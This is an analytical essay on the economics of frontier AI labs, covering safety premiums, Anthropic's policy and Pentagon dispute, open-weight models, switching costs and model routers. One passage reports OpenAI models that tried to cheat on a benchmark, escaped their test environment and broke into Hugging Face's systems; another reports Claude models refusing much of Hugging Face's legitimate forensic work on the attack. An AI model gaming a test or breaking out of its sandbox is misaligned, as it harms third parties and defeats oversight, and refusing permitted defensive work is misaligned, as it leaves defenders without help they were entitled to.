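Researchers can ask buyers in a survey how much they value safety, but buyers don't have to pay for what they say they value. A choice experiment is somewhat better. Researchers show buyers pairs of imaginary contracts that differ in price, accuracy, data rules and safety record, and estimate how much each feature affects the choice. If an independent safety audit adds 0.6 to a contract's score and each extra dollar a month takes away 0.02, buyers are treating the audit as worth $30 a month. But they still aren't spending real money, so the best test would be to offer the same model to randomly chosen customers with and without the audit, at different prices, and count how many buy it.

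Menlo's survey, Ramp's payment records, OpenRouter's traffic data and Anthropic's accounts record what customers bought, but they do not isolate a safety premium. Anthropic's models were among the best on the market, especially for programming, so customers who wanted only quality would have produced much the same data as customers who also cared about safety.

Prices in summer 2026 put a rough upper limit on what Anthropic was charging for trust. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $0.86 more per task than Kimi K3, which scored slightly higher, so the premium for trust was at most about $0.86. It was probably much less, because the price difference also reflected switching costs and quality differences that the index missed. Little of it can have been a premium for buying from an established American lab, since OpenAI's better-scoring GPT-5.6 Sol cost hardly more than K3. These are asking prices, and some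 customers may have refused to pay them.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that business customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices in July "despite the backlash over cost and restrictions". If so, customers saw at least some of the company's safeguards as a drawback that good models made up for. Cost was a more common complaint than safety. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that with AI "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

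Some buyers may still pay more for safety. A hospital may well pay more for a model that indicates when its answers are uncertain, and a bank may well pay more for a supplier it can sue. But they would be paying for reliable behaviour and legal cover, which any well-run supplier can offer. There is much less evidence that customers pay extra for a developer's good conduct.

### Anthropic's argument that safety is good business

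According to Dubach, Anthropic began with the idea that a safety-minded lab at the frontier could lead its rivals to raise their standards. The business case is that safety research makes models more dependable, customers pay for dependable models, and that revenue keeps the lab at the frontier, where it can influence how other labs behave.

Some safety research plausibly improves the product, since a model that does not hide its mistakes is both safer and more useful. But if rivals raise their standards, customers lose their safety reason for preferring Anthropic, so the plan could make the industry safer and still leave Anthropic without an advantage. Dubach thinks safety will most likely remain a constraint on Anthropic as it competes with other labs.

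A lab that profits from caution should find its promises easy to keep, and Anthropic's commitments are a useful test of this. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made the development of more capable models conditional on safeguards. Some people concerned about AI safety understood this as a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed the binding commitment in early 2026. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the commitment was in place when the company was worth $4 billion, remained until it was worth $183 billion, and was removed when it was worth $380 billion. The essay acknowledges that this timing does not show that the higher valuation caused the change.

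*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic can still pause but has removed its obligation to. The essay cites a prediction market on whether Anthropic's policy would ever lead to a pause. The probability fell from about a third to about 2%, with a drop at each revision of the policy. The fall may partly reflect traders' confidence that safeguards would be ready in time, but its timing suggests that they also responded to the changes in wording.

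A promise to pause is a strong signal only if the lab would have to keep it. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, each month was worth $3.5 billion, so a careless lab would hesitate to make a pledge that might delay it by several months. If the lab can rewrite the pledge, it risks only some embarrassment, so a careless lab could make the pledge too. The 2026 change therefore makes Anthropic's other voluntary promises weaker signals, even if Anthropic had good reasons for the change.

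The case for the change is reasonable, since a lab that pauses alone may lose its lead to less careful competitors without making the world safer. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its S-1, treats "pacing the frontier", or deliberately controlling the speed of AI development, as something the whole industry would have to do together. This makes sense as a policy but is nearly useless as a signal, because any lab can promise without risk to slow down if everyone else does.

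Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, whether or not other labs do the same. This could be a much better signal of safety, depending on the terms. If the evaluators can examine unreleased models, choose their own tests and publish their findings without permission, a careless lab would have good reason to keep them out. But if Anthropic can edit their reports or end the arrangement whenever it likes, a careless lab could offer the same thing.

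Anthropic's structure is harder to change than a policy document. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. However, Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He regards it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

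He also thinks that the S-1 plays down how willing Anthropic is to bear real costs for safety. That is a little surprising if safety sells, because a company that expected to benefit from costly caution would want to advertise it. But the S-1 is written for investors, who may worry more about the costs than customers do.

Commercial pressure may also work against safety. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced models, said in a personal capacity that such pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead with technology they thought could cause human extinction, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

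Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, so customers did not visibly punish it for changing its policy. But this figure does not isolate the effect of the policy change, because Anthropic's models were also improving and, at about the same time, the company did something that should have pleased customers who cared about its conduct.

### What the Pentagon dispute cost

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by telling all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security.

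A 2018 law allows an agency to exclude a technology supplier if there is a risk that somebody could sabotage or manipulate its product. The agency can refuse to buy from the supplier and stop its own contractors from using the product on agency work. Anthropic challenged its exclusion and lost two to one in the D.C. Circuit (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

The majority's reasoning matters for any lab that sells safety. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. The judges in the majority accepted that this left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. They rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because, in their view, the department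 had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

In a separate case in August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

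The direct cost of the dispute seems small. Government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, and 1% of that would be $810 million. But this figure leaves out business the government might have given Anthropic without the dispute. In June, the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single AI provider (Fortune, 2026).

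Commercial customers could matter far more. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the dispute could lead them to delay purchases, decide against buying or demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reports. It also said in the filing that it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have to disclose what might go wrong, so such warnings are not evidence that customers have left.

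Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms was a more convincing signal of principle than a published policy, because a lab that cared only about money would probably have accepted the terms. It is much weaker evidence that Claude is technically safer than other models. A customer worried about surveillance may trust Anthropic more for having refused, while one that needs a model to follow every lawful order may trust it less. The trust term in the price formula can therefore be negative, and for the Department of War it was negative enough to end the relationship.

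Other labs may now hesitate to send the same signal. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The technology industry association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and increased uncertainty for contractors.

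The dispute is part of a wider political problem. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. A Federal Trade Commission inquiry was already under way, and regulators could also examine its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Anthropic said it still expected to keep speaking out and supporting political groups.

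### When another lab has the accident

A lab cannot fully protect its reputation by being careful, because customers and governments may blame the whole industry for a competitor's accident. Suppose two labs each earn 50, and one of them has a serious accident. All customers then cut their spending on AI by a fraction x, and a fraction s of the unlucky lab's remaining business moves to the other lab. The other lab ends up with:

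50(1 − x)(1 + s)

This is more than 50 only if s is greater than x/(1 − x). If customers cut their spending by 20%, the careful lab has to win a quarter of its competitor's remaining business to stay where it was. New rules after the accident could also raise the careful lab's costs.

A smaller accident of this kind happened in July 2026. OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped their test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and was still holding back some of its largest training runs in mid-August.

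A competitor's accident had created demand for a trustworthy model, but Anthropic's safeguards led Hugging Face to use a free one instead. Hugging Face turned to Claude first when it investigated the attack, but Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation: "Their safety guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one." Hugging Face finished the job with a version of Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster.

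### Trusting a model because it is open

Supporters of open weights argue that customers should not have to trust a developer. Customers can test an open model as much as they like, run it on their own machines without sending confidential documents to anyone, and keep using the same version for years because the developer cannot withdraw it. Brookings adds that a model running locally responds faster and keeps working when the internet connection fails, which matters for drones and vehicles.

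The fear of losing access became much easier to understand after the US government's order forced Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos for nearly three weeks. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that, partly because of the shutdown, the British government was assessing what losing access to leading American models would cost the country. No promise from Anthropic could fully remove this risk, because the order came from Washington.

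The argument about inspection is less convincing than the argument about control. Programmers write open-source code for others to read, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and an engineer learns almost nothing by reading them. Researchers have to run the model, alter it or study its internal activity. They can do this more freely with open weights, but they may still miss a hidden flaw or harmful behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

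Open weights also give customers little legal protection. A developer that gives a model away usually promises nothing about how it will perform, so a customer that wants compensation for failures has to get that commitment from whoever hosts the model. A customer that runs the model itself takes on most of the responsibility.

Hugging Face's experience supports only the fairly narrow argument that a defender may need a model that will not refuse, running on machines the defender controls. The company didn't need to inspect the weights to benefit. GLM-5.2 would have been no more likely to refuse an attacker, so the incident doesn't show whether open models make the world safer overall. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, though the refusals are a real weakness of closed ones. The three levels of access that Anthropic introduced for security teams in October may solve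 the problem for companies it has already approved, but an unapproved company that discovers an attack may not have time to apply.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Shortly before, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. On July 24, technology companies published a letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models (Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. The list grew to more than 250 organizations, including Amazon, IBM and Palantir but not Anthropic.

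The letter's signatories argue that open weights lower costs, encourage competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of the weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models carry risks too, because outsiders may not notice when these models fail and because a few suppliers become "single points of failure". They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation, which they consider legitimate, from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

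The following Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios. The same day, Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, who denied that the company had ever advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about his main concerns. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which its army or secret police could use whether or not anyone else could download them. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with harmful aims of their own, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

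Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban: tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, while less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to limited cooperation because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

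He agrees with the letter that open models strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he does not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it would help attackers more, because they might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine programme takes years. He wants testing to settle the question, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open models safer.

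### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, calls Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture, meaning that the company serves its own interests by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. Sacks compared the regulator he thinks Amodei wants to a "DMV", the American driver-licensing office notorious for its queues, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China ignored the rules. In Sacks's summary of the disagreement, reported by Kahn, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's side thinks it is too powerful to leave in a few hands.

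Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier labs and help smaller competitors. Many of the laws it has supported apply only to the most advanced models, or exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Kahn points out that restaurants also have to follow safety rules, which are probably easier for large chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

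Exemptions matter because testing has a fixed cost. A $5 million test would take 10% of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million, and less than 0.01% of Anthropic's. An exemption protects the start-up, but not a developer like Moonshot, whose open models are close to the frontier. Regulators would also have to decide whether a model passes if users can remove its safeguards after downloading it. If it fails, the rule will hurt open models most, even if it wasn't intended to favour closed ones. Anthropic already pays for testing, so a law requiring everyone to test would reduce its competitors' cost advantage.

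Anthropic clearly stands to gain from some of what it proposes, which is a good reason to check its arguments but does not refute them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the most capable open models pose a serious extra risk. If Anthropic would warn about them whether or not the risk was real, the observer learns nothing from the warning, and the probability stays at 30%. If Anthropic would be 90% likely to issue the warning when the risk was real and 60% likely when it wasn't, the probability rises to 39%. A commercial motive can make a warning useless as evidence, but it gives the observer no reason to go below 30%. Tests that other people can repeat are better evidence than the warning.

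A company's record on proposals that would cost it money is also informative. Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese open models while acknowledging that it would protect American AI companies from competition. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and fines for violations. Axios reports that OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these requirements. A lab that only wanted to burden others would have little reason to support tests it would also have to undergo, unless it expected its competitors to find them harder.

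Other parts of the record support the critics. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic would have overridden many state laws. It would have overridden so many that Mowshowitz (2026), who does not oppose regulation, did not consider it clearly better than no bill in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic seems to want safety rules but to prefer ones it can accept, so the charge of capture seems too simple.

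Nvidia deserves the same scrutiny. It would sell more chips if more companies ran their own models, so it would probably defend open weights whether or not they were safe. Microsoft sells computing power to companies that run other developers' models, and signatories such as Fireworks AI and Together AI make money from hosting open ones. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would benefit from cheaper models. These interests do not refute the letter either. The Hugging Face case gives some support to its claim that defenders need capable models, but its claim that openness makes AI safer overall still needs evidence comparing the benefits to defenders with those to attackers.

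Google and OpenAI are more interesting signatories because both earn money from closed models that compete with free ones. Signing did little to harm their interests, since the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model and both companies already offer smaller open ones. It also let them avoid the isolation that Anthropic brought on itself.

Some signatories, including Comcast, DoorDash, Siemens and Uber, mainly buy AI or build it into their products. They would gain from lower prices, so they are not neutral, but they know what they want from a supplier. They said in the letter that customers want to avoid being locked in to a single provider. This is a stated preference, and any of them could sign the letter and still buy most of its AI from a closed lab.

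## Building products, distribution and switching costs

Labs earn more when customers find it hard to switch suppliers, although customers want switching to be easy. Another possible response to free models is therefore to build a product that customers would find hard to replace, or an audience that advertisers will pay to reach, rather than sell only access to a model. Anthropic has concentrated on products for businesses, while OpenAI is trying both.

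### How an agent becomes hard to replace

A company that calls a model through an API can sometimes replace it by changing a few lines of code. An agent is harder to replace because it has to fit into the way the company works. Claude Code, for example, reads a company's software, plans a change, writes and tests it, and saves it to the shared code. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work, followed in January 2026, and Anthropic says customers adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code.

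Customers who use such an agent gradually accumulate switching costs:

- **Stored context.** The agent keeps notes on how the code is organized and which conventions the team follows.
- **Custom tools.** Engineers connect it to the company's databases and internal software.
- **Permissions.** Administrators decide what it may read and change, and security staff have to approve the arrangement.
- **Staff habits.** People learn which jobs to hand over and how to describe them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool.
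- **Tuned tests.** The company writes instructions and checks to suit one model's strengths and usual mistakes.

Whether these costs stop a customer from leaving depends on how much the customer could save. Suppose a company has 200 developers who each use $500 of Claude a month, and another agent would do the same work for 30% less. The company would save $360,000 a year by switching. The table gives hypothetical switching costs.

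| Cost of moving | Engineers do the work | An agent does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting tools and permissions | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Rewriting and rerunning tests | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Time staff spend relearning | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Time for savings to cover it | 13 months | 8 months |

The savings would take thirteen months to cover the cost of the move, and either supplier could release a cheaper or better model next month, so the company might well stay. But if each developer used $1,500 a month, the savings would cover that cost in less than five months, or less than three with an agent's help. The customers who bring in the most revenue can therefore have the strongest reason to leave.

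### What makes leaving easier

Coding agents lower switching costs because moving a company's tools to another supplier is a programming job. A customer could use Claude Code to write most of the software needed to replace it, since Claude Code is good at this kind of work. Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a profile of the product, lists large reorganizations of existing code among the jobs that suit it best.

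Common interfaces also make switching easier. Many agents, including Claude Code, support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. A tool that follows the standard should work with another agent after modest changes. The notes an agent keeps are often ordinary text, which a different model can read. Customers can therefore take more of their experience with them when they switch, which weakens the lock-in that Xu and colleagues describe.

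Retiring old models also makes it easier for a lab's customers to switch to a competitor. Rijo points out that Anthropic's S-1 lists retired models and changing usage limits among the problems customers may face. A company that has to retune its tests for a new Claude model anyway can try a competitor's model at the same time with little extra work.

A customer may be able to switch models and keep the same agent. Claude Code uses Claude by default, but Artificial Analysis has tested it with other developers' models on 358 programming tasks. These are some of Amplifying's results for June 2026.

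| Model running inside Claude Code | Weights | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | Closed | 77.2 | $4.62 | 18 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | Closed | 67.2 | $1.60 | 9 minutes |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 52.7 | $2.26 | 22 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium effort | Closed | 51.3 | $1.27 | 7 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 50.5 | $0.76 | 42 minutes |
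| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 50.1 | $0.35 | 18 minutes |

Developers could keep the notes, tools and habits they use with Claude Code and pay another company for the model. Anthropic owns the software and could try to block this. In June it had little need to, because Opus 4.8 at medium effort scored 17 points higher than DeepSeek's model for an extra $1.25 per task. Every test used the same agent software, so the results suggest that Anthropic's advantage in coding came more from the model than from the product around it, though some of the difference may come from Anthropic having designed Claude Code around Claude.

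### What the spending gap shows

According to the S-1, Enterprise users without Claude Code spend an average of less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of those with it spend about $1,500. As Amplifying points out, this compares one group's average with the other's heaviest users, so the gap alone doesn't show that the product makes customers far more valuable.

If the remaining 95% of Claude Code users spent $75 each, the average for all of them would be about $146, twice the figure for non-users rather than 20 times. The filing does not give the real average or update Claude Code's revenue, so the latest official figure is still February's annualized $2.5 billion.

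Even a comparison of averages would not show that the product caused the extra spending. Companies are likely to give a coding agent to engineers who have a lot of code to write and a budget for it, and the engineers with the most suitable work probably sign up first. These people might have spent heavily on any good model. An agent also uses many more tokens per job than a chatbot. Anthropic could measure the product's effect by giving Claude Code to some randomly chosen teams before others and comparing how much each group spent on AI.

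Customers can spend heavily without being loyal, and some of their spending may be a mistake. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. A bill that large will lead a finance department to look at alternatives.

### Does integration outlast a benchmark lead?

PitchBook thinks Anthropic's real protection is how deeply customers have built Claude Code into their systems for testing and releasing software and for regulatory compliance. It argues that "a model swap does not dislodge" a product built in this deeply, and that open models lack the integration and support that keep customers paying more than $1 million a year. PitchBook published this in June, before the S-1 was public, and noted that it had assumed these protections were working when it set its score.

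Claude Code's own rise casts some doubt on that view. Cursor, a start-up that sells a coding tool built on several labs' models, was once among Anthropic's most important customers. According to Amplifying, a Cursor employee estimated that the company brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue before Claude Code launched. A year after the launch, Claude Code's annualized revenue was about half a billion dollars higher than Cursor's, and developers reported that they had switched. Anthropic gained because developers were willing to leave a coding tool they already used.

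Even the Department of War, a large and cautious organization with strict security rules, did most of the work of moving away from Claude within about four months. However, it was acting under orders and may not have cared much about the cost.

Many customers already use several suppliers, so they never have to switch completely. QbitAI (2026) reports in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both products let users choose between Claude and other labs' models.

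Customers' use of several suppliers makes PitchBook's claim less reassuring, even if it is true. A company can leave Claude Code connected to all its systems and still send half its new work elsewhere. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, so it would lose the income from that work while keeping the customer. Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that business customers tend to sign year-long deals, but a contract that fixes the price does not necessarily fix the amount they buy.

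PitchBook is probably right that integration lasts longer than some benchmark leads, which can disappear in weeks. But the newest models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so customers do adapt their work to a better model when it comes from the same lab, though moving to another lab is more trouble. On this evidence, integration gives a lab some months to catch up after it falls behind, and perhaps longer with its most cautious customers.

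### OpenAI's consumer audience

OpenAI has a second route because so many people use ChatGPT. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, compared with 27.4% for Google's Gemini and 5.4% for Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. PitchBook estimated in June that 50% to 60% of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers.

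Most of these users pay nothing. Willison reports that in February ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, or about 5.6%. OpenAI can earn something from the rest through advertising. It reported annualized ad revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion around Cyber Monday, or roughly $2 to $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in as much as advertising does from 80 to 120 users. Advertising would have to bring in several times more per person to support a frontier lab, although OpenAI has been selling ads for less than a year.

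As model costs fall, OpenAI and its competitors can all provide free conversations more cheaply. People have less reason to switch from ChatGPT to a competing chatbot because they are used to it and it has a memory of their earlier conversations.

A device would be a clearer complement, since better and cheaper models would make it more useful. It could also make ChatGPT the first assistant people turn to, without relying on a phone that Apple or Google controls. In 2025 OpenAI bought the hardware start-up of Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, but it does not yet list devices among its sources of revenue.

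Anthropic has stayed out of advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising tier or sponsored answers in the S-1. Anthropic still needs individual users, however, because software developers often try Claude themselves and then persuade their employers to buy it. 极客公园 (2026), in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, notes that Anthropic counts the computing it gives to free users as a sales and marketing expense. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that companies with stronger consumer products could win these users first. OpenAI could therefore use ChatGPT's audience to compete for Anthropic's business customers as well as to sell ads.

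### Giving away a weaker model

OpenAI has also hedged against open models by publishing some of its own. In August 2025 it released the gpt-oss models under a permissive licence while keeping its flagship models closed. These free models can reach customers who must run AI on their own machines. They also give developers a reason to learn OpenAI's tools instead of a Chinese competitor's, and some of those developers may later pay for a stronger model. A popular open model can attract a very large number of developers. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

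The free model could replace the lab's own cheap ones. The release costs the lab only the profit it would otherwise have kept. Suppose a lab makes $100 million a year in gross profit from a small paid model. If other companies' free models would take 30% of that anyway, and the lab's own free model would raise the loss to 40%, the release costs $10 million a year, not $40 million. If 1,000 companies adopt the free model, and each one that later buys the flagship brings in $500,000 of gross profit a year, the release breaks even if 20 of them buy it.

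Releasing a free model is a much worse deal if the model is good enough to take sales from the flagship, because the lab cannot withdraw it. But a model that is too weak attracts nobody. A free model from August 2025 would have little appeal beside Kimi K3, so a lab that wants this protection has to keep paying for new releases. As other free models improve, the lab has to give away more of what it used to sell in order to compete with them.

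### Partners with four roles

A lab also needs a way to reach customers, and Anthropic reaches many of its customers through Amazon and Google. Both companies invest in Anthropic, rent it computing power, sell Claude to their cloud customers, and have competing models.

Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 极客公园. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙) cites a Reuters estimate that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar spent through their platforms in 2025, or $351 million. At the same rate, marketplace fees for the first half of 2026 would have been about $1.25 billion.

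Anthropic pays for easier access to customers. A bank that already buys from Amazon can add Claude to its existing account and contract without approving a new supplier. Anthropic told investors that this gives it a reach any single organization would find hard to match. But the marketplace can also give the bank access to other developers' models through the same account, which makes it easier to switch away from Claude.

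龙 reports that the partners can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and the filing warns that this could affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote Claude. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

Amazon and Google cannot simply outvote Anthropic's founders. A preliminary filing projected that they would own 14.7% and 13.7% of the company after the share sale, but their shares generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their power comes from being Anthropic's suppliers and distributors. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

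Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic, because they would lose a huge customer and much of the value of their Anthropic shares if it failed. Rijo notes that in one quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic investment than it earned from advertising. These ties make it unlikely that either company would try to ruin Anthropic. They offer less protection against a partner that wants Anthropic to survive as a supplier but wants to keep the customers for itself.

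Anthropic has switching costs of its own. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move out of the data centre it rents from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, and either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice. Outsiders cannot easily count such ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus did not name the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion.

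### When Google chooses the model

On October 8, 2026, Google introduced the Gemini agent, which could make Claude a component of a Google product. Kurian (2026) describes the agent in *Gemini at Work 2026* as a single assistant for office work, research and programming. It works inside Gmail, Docs and Google's other applications, with the same memory, skills and controls in each. It includes a router, which is software that chooses a model for each task. Patience reports that the router currently chooses between Gemini and Claude based on quality and cost, and that Microsoft has released its own small model for routing requests.

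Routers remove most of the switching cost from the formula for a lab's highest price, because customers no longer have to do any work to change models. They also stop a lab from charging one price for easy and hard work together. In the earlier example, an open model costs $0.50 per task and a closed one succeeds ten percentage points more often. Suppose a customer has 900 tasks worth $2 each and 100 worth $200 each. If the customer has to choose one model for all 1,000 tasks, the lab can charge up to $2,680 in total. Running the tasks costs the lab $0.60 each, which leaves a profit of $2,080.

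With a router, the 900 easy tasks go to the open model. The lab can still make $1,990 on the other 100 if it raises its price to $20.50 per task, but only $208 if it keeps charging the old average of $2.68. A lab with a large lead can therefore tolerate routers if it changes its prices. It is worse off if the router can also choose a closed model that is nearly as good, and Google owns such a rival to Claude. In the earlier example, a rival like this limited the price of the hard task to $3.00, which would leave the lab with $240.

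Google has mixed incentives when its router chooses between Claude and Gemini, because it earns money from both. Suppose a customer pays $100 for work that Claude does through Google's cloud. Google keeps a $16 fee. If Anthropic pays Google $50 for chips that cost Google $30 to provide, Google makes another $20. Its 13.7% stake in Anthropic gives it a claim on nearly $5 of the $34 that Anthropic has left. In total, Google gains about $41. If Gemini could do the work on the same chips, Google would gain more by choosing Gemini whenever the customer would pay more than about $71 for it. This gives Google an incentive to favour Gemini in those cases, but it isn't evidence that the router does so. Google also has a reason not to, since an agent that often chose the worse model would lose customers.

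Patience argues that whoever chooses the model for a business "owns the customer relationship". Much of what makes an agent hard to replace supports his argument. The Gemini agent's memory, tools and permissions are tied to the customer's arrangement with Google, as are the habits the customer's staff develop. Google also learns which model succeeded at which task. If Google later stopped offering Claude, many users might hardly notice.

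Anthropic keeps more of the customer relationship if people ask for Claude by name, and Google's decision to offer a competitor's model suggests that some do. Anthropic also gets sales from office workers who might never have opened an account with it. Its best protection is to have its own agent in use at the same companies. It did this with Cursor, first supplying models for Cursor's product and then competing with it. But unlike Google, Cursor did not own an office suite, a cloud business or a frontier model.

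### Whether a lab with products is still a pure-play lab

A product protects a lab from free models only if customers pay for something besides the model. A lab can check this by estimating what would happen to the product's profits if an equally good model became free.

| Product | What brings in the money | If an equally good model became free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code as sold now | Use of Claude | Sales would fall, though switching costs would slow the fall |
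| An agent that works with any model and charges for itself | The agent | Profits could rise because its costs would fall |
| ChatGPT's advertising | The audience | Costs would fall, but other chatbots could take users |
| A device | The hardware | The device would become more useful, for rivals' customers too |

By this test, Anthropic is still a pure-play lab. Claude Code is a complementary asset that helps it sell Claude, and its success gives the pure-play strategy limited support. Anthropic has reached business customers and grown very quickly without advertising, a cloud business or devices, but its models were among the best available at the time. The tests of other models inside Claude Code suggest that the product would be much less attractive without Anthropic's models.

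A product that uses only its owner's models also can't switch to a competitor's model that would suit it better. Xu and colleagues considered a merger between a model developer and the company that builds on its model. The merged firm no longer charges itself a fee, so it invests more in fitting the model to the product, and its profits rise if that fitting adds enough value. But it gives up the option of using a competitor's model, and it can end up worse off when the fitting adds little. Anthropic has accepted this tradeoff with Claude Code, which falls behind whenever Claude does. Google's agent, by contrast, can use Claude when Claude is better.

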